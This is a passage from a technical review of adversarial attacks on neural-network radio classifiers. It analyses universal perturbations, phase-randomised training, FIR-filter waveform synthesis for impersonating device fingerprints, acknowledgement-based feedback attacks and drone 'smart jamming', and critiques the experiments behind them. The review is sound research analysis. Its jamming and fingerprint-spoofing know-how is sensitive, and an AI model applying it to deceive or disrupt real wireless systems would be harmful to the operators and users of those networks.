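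With one complex gain for the whole window, the samples keep their relative phases and the quarter formula applies. If each sample instead has an independent complex gain, averaging also removes every term in Q that links two samples, so only the power in each sample matters. More training or a larger network cannot recover a waveform shape that the channel always destroys. This limit also applies to Sinha and Soysal's statistical attacks, and to Kim and colleagues' attack if their gains have a phase.

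Partial knowledge of the phase is also useful. Suppose the attacker knows the phase at the start of the window, but the frequency offset could be anything up to F in either direction. The average gain at sample k is then

sin(2πFk) / (2πFk).

For offsets of up to 0.1% of the sample rate, it is still 0.90 after 128 samples. For offsets of up to 1%, it falls to zero at sample 50, so the attacker should put most of the power near the start.

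### A network that produces universal perturbations

In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021), Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used random phases to train an attack on modulation classifiers. They assume that the attacker doesn't know the signal in advance and can't synchronise its phase with the sender's, since that would probably require close coordination with the radios under attack.

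Their attacker trains a generator, a network that turns 256 random numbers into a perturbation of 128 complex samples. The generator has hidden layers of 5,000 and 1,000 units and about 6.5 million parameters. Each new set of random numbers gives another universal perturbation. This variety is meant to counter a defender who learns a fixed waveform and subtracts it.

Each training step generates one perturbation, scales it down if it exceeds the power limit, rotates it by a random phase angle and adds it to a batch of signals. The step then adjusts the generator to push the classifier's outputs further from its outputs for the clean signals. Training averages over phase across many batches, much as in Athalye and colleagues' method. Another term in the training objective favors differences between successive perturbations.

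The modulation test uses VT-CNN2 and RML2016.10a signals at an SNR of 10 dB. The PSR, measured at the receiver, runs from −20 to −10 dB, so the perturbation is never stronger than the noise. Bahramali and colleagues report the undefended accuracies only as curves, which fall from 69% without an attack to about 45% at the strongest perturbation. A version of the attack trained on a substitute network lowered accuracy slightly less.

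Without a defence, the generator was hardly better than Sadeghi and Larsson's single universal perturbation. In an earlier version of the paper, Bahramali and colleagues write that it had no advantage. This is expected because the generator sees neither the signal nor the phase, so its average result over many perturbations can't beat that of its best one, which an attacker could send every time. A generator can still do better if it is easier to train, which is the reason Bahramali and colleagues give for its advantage against learned communication links. For the modulation classifier, training the generator took 5 seconds, compared with 20 for the single perturbation.

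### Subtracting the perturbation

The generator's advantage appears when the receiver uses a defense. If the receiver estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, the single universal perturbation lowers accuracy only from 69% to 67%, while the generator's perturbations lower it to 23%.

The 23% accuracy is well below the accuracy without any defence. The defender in this test knows the generator's architecture and has the same training data, but she trains her own generator and subtracts one of its perturbations from the received signal. Bahramali and colleagues acknowledge that this strengthens the attack. Phase training is a likely explanation, since subtracting a waveform is the same as adding it with a 180-degree phase shift. If the perturbations work at every phase, the defender has added a second attack to the first. The 46-point drop therefore reflects the harm done by the defence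 as well as the attacker's strength.

The 67% also depends on generous assumptions. The defender sends 10,000 known pilot signals, subtracts each from the received signal and averages the remainders. If the perturbation arrived with a new random phase each time, this average would shrink towards zero. The defence can work only if the phase stays constant or the defender knows it.

A simple average of the pilots was initially effective against the generator too, which Bahramali and colleagues attribute to its perturbations being too similar. Rewarding the generator for more varied perturbations overcame this defence. They also tried randomised smoothing, in which the receiver classifies many noisy copies of a signal and gives a label only when the results agree clearly enough. In the best setting, it labelled only half of the signals, and 90% of those labels were correct.

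### Did the phase training help?

The modulation experiment includes noise and a random phase rotation, but no fading, multipath or frequency offset. The rotation is a reasonable model of a slowly changing channel with no echoes and a fixed received power. The whole evaluation is simulated, and Bahramali and colleagues leave tests with real radios to future work.

They also did not isolate the benefit of phase training, because they used it in every run of their own attack. The comparison with the single universal perturbation can't replace a run without phase training, because they do not specify whether they rotated that perturbation during the test. If they did, phase training added almost nothing, since a perturbation computed without it did about as well. Otherwise, the generator handled random phases with almost no loss of effectiveness.

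There is a reason to expect universal perturbations to tolerate rotation even without special training. Let R be the rotation. The classifier receives

x + Rd = R(R⁻¹x + d).

If the classifier's answer does not change when the whole input rotates, it responds as if it had received R⁻¹x + d, which is an unrotated perturbation on a rotated signal. If the attacker's example signals already come in all phases, R⁻¹x is just as typical as x. A perturbation that works on all these signals then works at any phase, because averaging over the signals also averages over relative phase. It also already has the drawback of phase robustness, which is that its first-order effect averages to zero over the signals. The same argument applies to time shifts and would explain why Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation survived them.

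Real classifiers only partly meet the first condition, and the example signals may not meet the second. Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that universal perturbations for images were not inherently robust to transformations. For radio, Sandler and colleagues called random phase offsets when computing perturbations "crucial" for transmission over a real channel (*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, 2022).

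### Later attacks trained over many distortions

The most detailed recent measurements concern a different target, networks that identify the type of jamming a radar receives. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, disguise a jamming signal so that the radar's network classifies it as another type. They split the signal at random points into three segments, shift each by a small random time, then apply either random noise or a random phase rotation to it. The attack averages the gradient over ten such draws at each of 20 steps.

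Bahramali and colleagues tested the attack in simulation on nine networks and ten types of jamming. The table shows average success rates on undistorted signals, against the network used to compute the attack and against the other eight.

| Distortions in the average | Same network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 43.9% |
| Time shift | 86.0% | 52.1% |
| Noise or phase rotation | 91.4% | 65.2% |
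| Time shift, then noise or phase rotation | 85.0% | 67.5% |

The full method raised the success rate by 24 points against unfamiliar networks and lowered it by 8 against the familiar one. Most of the gain depended on splitting the signal. Without the split, when each distortion covers the whole signal as it would in a simple channel, success was only 47.3% against unfamiliar networks and fell to 64.3% against the familiar one. Giving each segment its own phase seems to keep the perturbation from relying on one network's peculiarities, but a signal split this way doesn't resemble one that has travelled a radio path.

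The number of draws per step mattered less. Success against other networks rose from 59.9% with one draw to 67.5% with ten and 69.4% with twenty. Computing one perturbation took 0.55 seconds with one draw, 0.80 with ten and 1.72 with twenty.

Xing and colleagues also tested whether perturbations survive distortion. They counted only signals that the network classified correctly when distorted in the same way without a perturbation, which separates the attack's effect from the channel's. They started with 256 examples that all fooled the network. Under shifts of up to 30 samples and rotations through the full circle, their attack still succeeded 100% of the time, while the methods they compared it with dropped to about 72% at some settings.

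In this test, the signal and perturbation rotate together, as they do when one transmitter sends both, so methods without phase training could keep most of their effect. The 28-point advantage does not measure how well the attack would work with an unknown phase difference between two transmitters, which is the problem Bahramali and colleagues trained for.

Lu and colleagues' attack on modulation classifiers also averages over random channels. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation Method Based on Frequency Domain Transformation and Channel Awareness*, instead use a neural network to estimate the channel from pilot signals and fit the perturbation to that estimate. They report that their attack succeeded 79.9% of the time, 16.3% higher than a version without channel information. This gain comes from knowing the channel, so it doesn't show how well averaging over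 many channels would work.

A generator can also take the channel as an input, as in *Intelligent Disruption* (2026), which attacks learned communication links whose channels change quickly as the target moves. The generator can then adapt each perturbation to the current channel, including its phase, and recover the first-order effect that averaging loses. However, the attacker needs up-to-date measurements of the path to the receiver, which averaging was meant to make unnecessary.

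Training over many channels may vary only the legitimate signal's path. In one test in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, the attacker computes a perturbation on one set of channels and uses it on others, but adds it directly at the receiver's antennas. Success in this test shows that the perturbation can work when the legitimate signal's channel, H, changes, but the test doesn't cover the attacker's own channel, G.

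In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked neural networks that recognise individual transmitters by their hardware flaws. They used real signals from ten LoRa devices, which are low-power radios for connected sensors. A universal perturbation computed with other devices and another network made the target network misidentify 81.7% of packets. They added it digitally at the classifier's input, after synchronisation and frequency correction, so it never crossed a radio channel.

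Receiver processing is harder to include in the average than a phase rotation, because the method needs a gradient through every distortion. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) calls a worst-case over-the-air attack intractable for classical optimisation, since automatic gain control and synchronisation lack usable gradients. It therefore adds perturbations after those stages. A rough model of the stages might be enough for an attacker. Athalye and colleagues treated their printer's colour errors as simple random changes, and the printed turtle still fooled the classifier. Unlike those colour errors, though, a receiver's gain and timing settings may change in response to the perturbation.

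## Attacks through multipath: Restuccia and colleagues, 2022

The simulated channels so far scale and rotate each sample of a perturbation but never mix one sample with the next. Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, included echoes in the attack's equations. They also designed an attacker that doesn't need to know the channel because it learns from the receiver's responses. The group, at Northeastern University in Boston, had posted most of this work as a preprint, *Hacking the Waveform* (2020). The attacks on a modulation classifier were simulated. The test with real radios targeted a different network, one that recognises individual devices.

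### An echo as a filter

In the Northeastern model, an attacker who transmits the samples d[n] reaches the receiver as

z[n] = h₀d[n] + h₁d[n−1] + … + h_(K−1)d[n−K+1] + w[n],

where w is noise and the K complex numbers h are the taps of a finite impulse response (FIR) filter. Each tap is the gain of a path that arrives a certain number of samples late. At 20 million samples per second, one sample of delay corresponds to 15 metres of extra path. The legitimate signal passes through a filter of its own. Restuccia and colleagues treat the taps as constant for as long as the channel hardly changes, which is more realistic than Kim and colleagues' separate gain for every sample.

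Suppose an attacker wants to add +1, −1, +1 and −1 to four consecutive samples. The direct path has a gain of 1, and an echo with a gain of 0.8 arrives one sample later.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Echo | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Received | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Only the first value arrives unchanged. The next three shrink to a fifth of their size, and the echo of the last value falls on a sample the attacker meant to leave alone. If the gradient has the same shape as the perturbation, the first-order effect on the four samples drops from 4 to 1.6. The same echo would raise the effect of a constant perturbation of +1 from 4 to 6.4. This channel suppresses fast changes and amplifies slow ones, and an echo of opposite sign would do the reverse.

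More generally, if the attacker sends the gradient g itself, the first-order effect is

‖g‖² · Re(h₀ + h₁ρ₁ + h₂ρ₂ + …),

where ρ_k is the correlation between g and a copy of itself delayed by k samples. For an irregular gradient these correlations are close to zero. The echoes then contribute little in either direction, and the direct path's contribution remains. Multipath is therefore less destructive than an independent phase error on every sample, provided that one path dominates and the attacker has its phase right.

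### Jamming a signal or filtering one's own

Restuccia and colleagues define two attacks. In one, called waveform jamming, a separate transmitter sends a short pattern on top of someone else's signal and repeats it until it covers the transmission. They do not assume the pattern and the signal are synchronised. In some of the simulations the pattern is only two or eight samples long, while the classifier's window is 1,024 samples long.

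The repetition has an advantage that the papers do not mention. A pattern that repeats every eight samples consists of eight evenly spaced tones, and the echoes act as a filter that can only change the strength and phase of each tone. After the first few samples, the received perturbation therefore repeats every eight samples too. A timing error only shifts the pattern, so the attacker has to allow for eight possible alignments instead of 1,024. But the attacker has very few waveforms to choose from. A two-sample pattern is a constant plus an alternation at the edge of the sampled band, where a receiver's filter would normally suppress it. The attacker also still does not know the perturbation's phase relative to the legitimate signal.

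In waveform synthesis, the attacker transmits only its own signal x, after passing it through an FIR filter with taps φ. The receiver gets

z = x ⊛ φ ⊛ h + w,

where ⊛ stands for convolution, the weighted sum of delayed samples in the channel equation. The attacker wants the network to report a chosen wrong class while the receiver can still decode the message.

Two such filters give the same result in either order, as long as the channel does not change. The receiver gets its usual echo-affected signal with φ applied on top, so the echoes cannot smear the attacker's change as they smear an added perturbation. The weakness is that φ looks like part of the channel. Training on signals with many different echoes already exposes a classifier to distortions of this kind. A receiver that estimates the channel from known pilot signals will measure φ and h together and cancel both, unless the transmitter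 leaves the pilots unfiltered.

*Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020) proposes filters for hiding a sender's modulation from an eavesdropper. It argues that added perturbations take transmit power away from the message and are hard for the friendly receiver to remove. With a filter, the sender and receiver can share a key, and the receiver applies the inverse filter.

### One waveform for many windows

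The attacker cannot know the next stretch of signal or the channel it will pass through, so Restuccia and colleagues optimise one waveform over S consecutive windows, which they call slices. Let f_c(z) be the probability that the network assigns to class c, and let z_s be window s as received, with the jamming included. The non-targeted jammer solves

minimise (1/S) Σ f_true(z_s), subject to BER(z_s) ≤ B for every window and ‖d‖² ≤ E.

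The limit B on the bit error rate keeps the legitimate message decodable. Otherwise the victim might notice the attack and switch to another frequency. The limit E caps the jammer's energy.

A targeted jammer instead maximises the average of f_target − f_true. Maximising f_target alone can fail. In an example from Restuccia and colleagues, the attack raises the target class's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 but leaves the true class at 0.6. If the attacker's own class is also one of the network's classes, the objective includes a penalty for revealing it. The synthesis attack optimises an objective of the same form over the filter taps φ.

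To solve these problems, they move the limits into the objective with Lagrange multipliers and follow the gradient. A jamming sample d[m] affects the received samples m to m + K − 1, each through a different tap. By the chain rule, the gradient at the attacker's antenna is

h₀\*g[m] + h₁\*g[m+1] + … + h_(K−1)\*g[m+K−1],

with g the gradient at the classifier's input, written as complex numbers. (For a repeated pattern, the attacker adds up this expression over all repetitions.) This is Kim and colleagues' G\*g for a channel with echoes. In the two-tap example it equals 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −1, so the best perturbation puts most of its power into the last sample, whose echo falls outside the four. At the same transmitted power, the effect rises from 1.6 to 2.1.

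The papers' derivation carelessly replaces f_c(z) with f_c(z_A), the output for the attacker's signal alone, on the grounds that the attacker cannot control the legitimate signal. Because the network is nonlinear, the attacker has to take the gradient at the sum of the two signals.

A waveform that serves many windows is weaker in each of them. If the S gradients are equally long and every pair has a correlation of c, the best common perturbation achieves on average

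√((1 + (S − 1)c) / S)

of the first-order effect that a tailor-made one would have. For 100 windows and a correlation of 0.1, this is a third, so matching the tailor-made effect takes about nine times the power. If the windows also differ by a random phase between attacker and signal, c is close to zero and the common effect almost disappears as S grows.

The group saw a similar loss when it used filters to help a classifier. In *DeepFIR* (2020), by most of the same researchers, the receiver computes a filter that makes a transmitter easier to recognise and sends it back to the transmitter. With recordings from twenty nominally identical radios, a filter fitted to one slice improved accuracy on that slice by about 57%, but by only 35% over a longer run of slices. Restuccia and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the channel. When another radio used a device's filter to pass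 for that device, its success rate fell from 12% to 6%. The system in *Can You Fix My Neural Network?* (2021) generates a new filter for each channel condition.

### Results on 24 modulations

The simulated target is a network with seven convolutional layers, trained on RadioML 2018.01A. It classifies 60% of the test windows correctly without an attack, and random guessing among 24 modulations would be right 4% of the time. The attacker knows the network's parameters, optimises the waveform on one set of signals and applies it to another. Restuccia and colleagues tried three channels between attacker and receiver. For the non-targeted jammer, their statements about relative accuracy give these figures:

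| Attacker's channel | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| No fading | 60% | about 20% |
| Rayleigh fading, no path loss ("high SNR") | 60% | about 30% |
| Rayleigh fading, 20 dB path loss ("low SNR") | 60% | only plotted; falls with rising power |

The abstract's claim that the attacks cut accuracy "up to 3x" matches the first row, so the headline number comes from the condition without fading, even though the study is about attacks through real channels. With fading, the attack lowered accuracy by 30 points instead of 40, although the path loss was still zero.

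That ten-point difference is hard to attribute to echoes. The equations allow any number of taps, but the description of the experiment mentions only Rayleigh fading and noise, without giving the number of taps or their delays. It also doesn't specify whether the attacker optimised the waveform for the same channels used in the test. If so, the attacker knew the channel exactly. Otherwise, the attacker had to handle an unknown phase, and halving the accuracy would be a much stronger result.

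The attack's power is also unclear. Restuccia and colleagues limit the waveform's amplitude to a value ε, which ranges from 0.2 to 30 in the low-SNR plots, but do not convert it to a PSR. If the legitimate signals have an average power of 1, an amplitude of 0.2 corresponds to a PSR of about −14 dB at the attacker's antenna, and an amplitude of 10 corresponds to 20 dB. After 20 dB of path loss, a perturbation with an amplitude of 10 is still as strong as the signal, and one with an amplitude of 30 is almost ten times as strong. An ordinary jammer would do serious damage at that level, and the experiment does not compare the attack with noise of equal power. Restuccia and colleagues write that the victim could easily detect attacks with large ε by monitoring received energy or bit errors.

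The bit error limit is also hard to check. In a shorter workshop paper, also called *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (2020), Restuccia and colleagues say they could not report bit error rates because all the datasets are static. The 2022 paper adds a check for one type of signal, aircraft position beacons, where filtering caused no additional bit errors, but it gives no such figure for the modulation data.

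The targeted jammer could steer the classifier towards most digital modulations, including on-off keying, phase-shift keying and QAM. It rarely succeeded when the target was AM, FM or GMSK, a smooth form of frequency-shift keying used in older mobile phones. In the synthesis attack, with filters of four or eight taps and ε of 0.2, the classifier almost never recognised the attacker's true modulation. Without fading, the attacker could imitate many other modulations. Restuccia and colleagues do not make the same claim for the fading channels, and they show the success rates only as coloured grids.

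Optimising these white-box attacks took about 26 hours, while a channel with moving people or vehicles changes within milliseconds. The optimised attacks therefore have to work for channels and signals that the attacker has not seen.

### The radio test: five devices

The attack on the radio testbed targeted a radio fingerprinting network, which tells transmitters apart by their hardware flaws, rather than a modulation classifier. Sandler and colleagues later attacked modulation classifiers between real radios. The testbed has 64 antennas hanging from the ceiling of an office of about 200 square metres. Five software-defined radios of the same model transmitted the same wifi signal. The receiver corrected for the channel using wifi's pilots and training sequences, and the network then classified 288 IQ samples at a time.

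The network identified the genuine radios correctly 59% of the time. Restuccia and colleagues then had five other radios each imitate one of them. When the attackers sent their own signals, the network classified them as the intended radio 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance with five radios. When they replayed recordings of the genuine radios, the rate rose to 30%, only about a quarter of the way from chance to the network's accuracy on the genuine radios.

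Restuccia and colleagues attribute the weak result to the channel. A replayed signal crosses two channels, one on the way to the eavesdropper and one on the way to the receiver, but it also passes through the eavesdropper's receiving hardware and the attacker's transmitting hardware, and the network is designed to detect hardware flaws. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) gives this as the reason why replay is widely thought to have limited effect, and *Replicating the Signature* (2026) traces the same explanation to early replay studies. Since the receiver also corrected for the channel, hardware may well have mattered more here. Replaying the recordings over a cable would have separated the two causes.

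The channel alone can also cause a replay to fail, as a simulation in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air* (2020) shows. In the simulation, a network decides whether a signal comes from a legitimate transmitter. Random signals deceived it 7.86% of the time. Replayed signals deceived it only 36.2% of the time, because they arrived with a different power and phase from the originals.

For the attack, the group built FIRNet, a neural network whose layers are FIR filters. Training starts with a filter that leaves the signal almost unchanged. The attacker picks a device to imitate, filters an ordinary wifi signal, transmits it and observes the fingerprinting network's output probabilities. Training then adjusts the filter's taps to raise the probability of the chosen device. ε controls how far the filter may alter the signal.

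- With ε = 0.1, the network assigned all the filtered signals to a single device, so the attack failed.
- With ε = 1, the attack succeeded 79% of the time.
- With ε = 10 and 20 taps, it succeeded 97% of the time.

The 97% is far above the 59% that the genuine devices achieved, so FIRNet found distortions that the network associates with a device more strongly than that device's own signals. Restuccia and colleagues call the distortion minimal because the average tap values stayed below 1 and fifteen of the twenty were close to zero. However, they do not report how many packets the receiver could still decode.

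If FIRNet had filtered the whole packet, including the pilots, the receiver's channel correction should have removed much of the filter's effect. The high success rate suggests that the filter acted on the payload alone or that the correction was imperfect, but the papers do not specify which.

The test is good evidence that an attacker can learn to deceive one network in one office. It can't show how much less effective a modulation attack becomes over the air, because the target, the type of perturbation and the attacker's knowledge all differ from those in the modulation simulations.

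### What feedback replaces

FIRNet's attacker observes

O = D(P(H(x))),

where x is the transmitted waveform, H the channel, P the receiver's processing and D the classifier. If the attacker can see O for any x it sends, it does not have to know any of the three separately. Feedback replaces the channel measurement and the network's parameters. It also covers gain control and synchronisation.

Restuccia and colleagues propose to minimise the loss by stochastic gradient descent, but an attacker can calculate only the value of the loss from the outputs, not its slope with respect to the taps. The attacker could estimate the slope by changing one number at a time. Twenty complex taps contain 40 real numbers, so each step would take 41 batches of transmissions, one for each number and one for comparison. That is feasible for a short filter but far less so for a perturbation with 1,024 freely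 chosen complex samples. The papers do not describe such a procedure, and they report a training time of six hours on a computer with a graphics processor.

Few receivers broadcast their classifier's probabilities. As an alternative, Restuccia and colleagues suggest counting acknowledgements, the short messages that confirm a received packet. If the receiver acknowledges A out of M packets, the attacker uses (M − A)/M as the loss. The success rate measured over 100 packets has a standard error of up to five percentage points, which would hide the effect of a small change to the taps. To detect that effect, the attacker would have to send many more packets while the channel stays the same.

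The acknowledgement must also depend on the classifier's output. It does if an access point rejects packets from devices it doesn't recognise. It can also do so if a receiver classifies the modulation to choose a demodulator, because a wrong choice causes decoding errors and the receiver doesn't send an acknowledgement. An ordinary wifi receiver reads the modulation from the packet header, so it would acknowledge the packet regardless of a classifier's output.

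This form of learning is impossible against the eavesdropper in Flowers and colleagues' scenario, because a passive listener sends nothing back. Some listeners do reveal their classifier's output by what they do next, such as a jammer that attacks only BPSK or the frequency-borrowing radio in Kim and colleagues' study of substitute networks. Ma and colleagues object to query-based attacks on fingerprinting because the victim will not cooperate. A sender could instead practise over the air against its own receiver. It would learn to handle its transmitter's hardware and some typical echoes, but not the particular channel, filter and network of an unknown eavesdropper.

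Varkatzas and Argyriou (2023), in *Waveform Manipulation Against DNN-based Modulation Classification Attacks*, avoid both feedback and gradients. Their sender multiplies the signal by

exp[j(δf/f_m) sin(2πf_m t)],

which swings the phase back and forth f_m times per second without changing the power. The friendly receiver gets δf and f_m in encrypted form and reverses the swing. The sender applies it only to the payload, so that an eavesdropper cannot measure it from the preamble and cancel it like a channel. In simulations with ten modulations, suitable settings pushed the eavesdropper's accuracy below 10%, about the level of guessing. Echoes raised it only slightly compared with flat fading.

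The printed settings make this result hard to interpret. Both frequencies are at most 100 Hz, and a window of 1,024 samples at 40 MHz lasts 26 microseconds, so the phase changes by less than one degree within a window. The manipulation is then practically a constant rotation, which a classifier built for unsynchronised reception should tolerate.

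## Attacks sent between software-defined radios: Sandler and colleagues, 2022

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) sent perturbations from one radio to another and measured their effect on a modulation classifier, whereas the Northeastern radio test attacked a network that recognises devices. They also transmitted clean signals and equal-power noise for comparison. Over a few metres, the perturbations worked nearly as well as in simulation, but the two radios shared a clock through a cable and the channel between them was easy.

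Sandler and colleagues work at Intellisense Systems in Torrance, California, and the US Navy funded the project. They aim to hide a sender's modulation from jammers and interceptors, so most of the tests are same-transmitter attacks. In the last test, a second radio sends the perturbation.

### Perturbations computed in advance

At ten million samples per second, a window of 1,024 samples lasts about 100 microseconds. The strongest attack in the study, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes 50 steps for each window, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. This is far too slow for a radio that has to keep transmitting. Sandler and colleagues therefore used universal perturbations, which the sender computes beforehand and adds to its signal.

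In each round, their algorithm picks a random training signal, rotates it by a random phase, computes a perturbation for it and adds this to a running total. Whenever the total grows longer than a limit ε, the algorithm shrinks it back. Sandler and colleagues call the rotation crucial to making the perturbations work over a real channel, but they do not report the accuracy without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

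If the classifier treated all rotations alike, a same-transmitter attack would not need this rotation. The classifier was trained on randomly rotated signals, and Sandler and colleagues found this training crucial for recognising signals received over the air. As in Flowers and colleagues' simulations, however, the training apparently did not make the network respond the same way to rotated perturbations.

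They also computed class-specific perturbations, one for each modulation. A sender knows its own modulation and seldom changes it, so it only has to load the matching waveform. A separate transmitter that sends perturbations on behalf of other radios would first have to identify their modulation.

Sandler and colleagues attacked a version of O'Shea and colleagues' residual network, trained on RadioML 2018.01A. It classified 82.5% of signals correctly at SNRs above 10 dB and 51.2% at 0 dB. For the attacks, they used only signals with an SNR above 25 dB. Their example of a universal perturbation has an ε of 8, which is a PSR of −12 dB if the signals have an average power of 1.

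In simulation, all three attacks lowered accuracy substantially. Gaussian noise of equal power had almost no effect, and neither did the universal perturbation with its values shuffled into random order. The shuffled copy has the same power and peaks as the original, so neither property can explain the attack's success. But shuffling also spreads the power evenly over the sampled band, as white noise does. A stricter control would use noise with the perturbation's own spectrum, to test whether the attack depends on the exact waveform or only on putting power at frequencies to which the network is sensitive.

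PGD usually did the most damage, but the class-specific perturbations did more at low power. PGD searches for a perturbation for each signal separately, and the class-specific perturbation is one of the options, so a perfect search would do at least as much damage. The PGD results therefore understate what an attacker with enough computing time could achieve.

When Sandler and colleagues designed universal attacks to produce one particular wrong answer, the network tended to classify the signal as a form of AM or, less often, 128-QAM, whatever the target. A sender could use these attacks to hide its modulation but could hardly choose which modulation the network would report instead.

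### From simulation to sixteen feet

In the radio tests, an Ettus X300 transmitted to an Ettus N200 at 5 GHz with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. The radios stood 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart in line of sight. Sandler and colleagues also ran one test at 16 feet without line of sight.

Without an attack, accuracy on RadioML signals was 5.4% lower over the 4-foot link than in the simulation; with an attack, it was 3.7% lower. Over the rest of the range, accuracy fell by less than 1% in both cases, although the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB.

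If these figures are percentage points, the gap between clean and attacked accuracy shrank by only 1.7 points when the signals went over the air. The gap would shrink somewhat even if the perturbation arrived perfectly, because the attack already causes some of the errors that the radio link would cause. The result therefore does not clearly show that the channel weakened the attack. Attacked accuracy fell by 3.7 points, which on its own would suggest that the attack became stronger.

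Sandler and colleagues attribute the initial loss to the network having been trained only on simulated signals. But DeepSig's dataset also contains recordings, so some of these signals may already have crossed a radio channel before the X300 transmitted them.

RadioML does not include the transmitted bits, so Sandler and colleagues generated a second dataset in Matlab. They list fifteen modulations from four families: phase-shift keying, frequency-shift keying, QAM and APSK, which arranges its symbols in rings. A network with the same architecture reached more than 99% accuracy on this second dataset.

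With this dataset, Sandler and colleagues also sent the two controls, noise and the shuffled perturbation, over the air. Neither lowered accuracy much, but the real perturbation did. The experiment therefore covers clean signals, attacked signals and equal-power noise, each in simulation and between real radios. All six measurements are needed to determine how much of the perturbation's advantage over noise survives transmission. Sandler and colleagues present them in a bar chart, which shows that most of the advantage survived but is not precise enough to calculate the exact gap.

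### When noise washes out the attack

Before using the radios, Sandler and colleagues simulated a channel that adds Gaussian noise after the perturbation. As the noise grew, the universal and class-specific attacks, the ones a sender can use in real time, weakened until attacked signals were no harder to classify than clean signals with the same noise. PGD was still effective at a PNR of 0 dB.

This limits what can be concluded from the radio results. In the test of bit errors, the perturbation was 14 dB weaker than the signal, so an eavesdropper with an SNR of 14 dB receives as much noise as perturbation. The classifier still recognises most clean signals at that SNR, so there may be a range of SNRs in which the classifier works well but a universal attack does not.

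The radio tests apparently stayed out of that range. The classifier's accuracy under attack did not recover as the radios moved apart, so the receiver's noise must have remained well below the perturbation. At a greater distance or lower transmit power, the same attack could fail because the SNR is too low, even if the channel left the perturbation's shape intact.

The noise level at which a universal perturbation stops working depends on the network. Bahramali and colleagues' perturbations still lowered VT-CNN2's accuracy by about 24 percentage points when the perturbations and the noise were equally strong.

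### The cost in bit errors

Sandler and colleagues measured the bit error rate over the air with the perturbation 14 dB below the signal, or at 4% of its power. Averaged over all the modulations, the rate was less than 1% higher than with Gaussian noise of the same power. The perturbations also caused slightly more errors than noise in simulation, especially at high SNRs. Sandler and colleagues suggest that the repeating waveform may produce beat frequencies, or that whatever confuses the classifier also interferes with decoding.

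The comparison with noise omits the damage that the noise itself does. By the standard formulas, white noise at this level causes practically no errors in BPSK and QPSK but corrupts about 3% of the bits in 128-QAM, even with an ideal matched filter at the receiver. A sender using high-order modulation would therefore suffer noticeably more damage than one would expect from the 1%, and an average over fifteen modulations doesn't show this difference.

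The test used a simple friendly receiver that found the timing, amplitude and phase by comparing the received signal with the transmitted one, which a real receiver could do only for a known preamble. But a real friendly receiver could know the universal perturbation and subtract it, which Sandler and colleagues did not try. An eavesdropper who learned the perturbation could also subtract it, which is why Bahramali and colleagues trained a generator to keep changing it.

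### A second radio sends the perturbation

Sandler and colleagues call the separate-transmitter attack "smart jamming". They imagine a swarm of drones, most of which carry radios that cannot alter their waveforms. One drone with a software-defined radio would broadcast a perturbation for the whole swarm. It would need much less power than a conventional jammer and would work without disrupting the swarm's own communication.

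To test the idea with only two devices, they sent the perturbation from the X300 and used separate antennas on the N200 to send and receive the RadioML signals. They randomised the delay between the two transmissions. The attack was moderately less effective than when one device sent both the signals and the perturbation, a loss they describe as minor in the paper's conclusion.

Several things could have caused the loss. The perturbation's phase was unrelated to the signal's, and the perturbation could start anywhere in the classifier's window. Sandler and colleagues reason that a universal perturbation needs no synchronisation because it works on any input, but this accounts only for changes in the signal it is added to. A delay also shifts the perturbation within the window, and position mattered in Flowers and colleagues' simulation. The random delays tested both effects together.

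Power may also have played a part. When one device sends both the signal and the perturbation, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the same at the receiver as at the transmitter. Here the signal travelled only between two antennas of the same radio, while the perturbation came from another device. Without the PSR at the receiver for both arrangements, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a weaker perturbation from that of a less suitable one.

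Even so, this test used real hardware for the case r = Hx + Gd + n, where signal and perturbation take different paths. At 5 GHz the wavelength is six centimetres, too short for anyone to have set the relative phase by placing the antennas carefully. The attack's success supports the idea that a perturbation computed over random phases can work without knowledge of the channel, at least at short range and high SNR.

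### An easy channel

In free space, with no obstacles or reflections, received power falls with the square of the distance, so it should drop by 12.0 dB between 4 and 16 feet. Sandler and colleagues measured a total drop of 11.8 dB, which is close to the free-space value and so gives no evidence of a deep fade.

Echoes were probably present but short. One sample lasts 100 nanoseconds, in which a radio wave travels 30 metres. An echo from a wall might travel six metres farther than the direct signal and arrive 20 nanoseconds late, a fifth of a sample. Such an echo mostly changes the signal's overall gain and phase. It also tilts the spectrum slightly, because its phase relative to the direct signal varies by 72 degrees across the 10 MHz band. An echo in a city that travels 300 metres farther would arrive ten samples late and mix parts of the perturbation that are ten samples apart.

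Blocking the line of sight makes echoes stronger relative to the direct path, but at 16 feet indoors it does not delay them much more. Sandler and colleagues interpret the small change in accuracy as evidence that real channel effects do not reduce the attack's efficacy within the range they tested. Their measurements cover weakening with distance and a nearly constant gain and phase, but they include little of the kind of multipath in Restuccia and colleagues' equations and none of the changing channels of moving drones.

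### What the clock cable removed

Sandler and colleagues connected the radios' clocks by cable to avoid frequency offset, which they considered outside the scope of their work. The cable had little effect on timing, because even without it, clocks that differed by 2.5 parts per million would drift by only one sample in 400,000. The same difference would matter much more at the carrier frequency.

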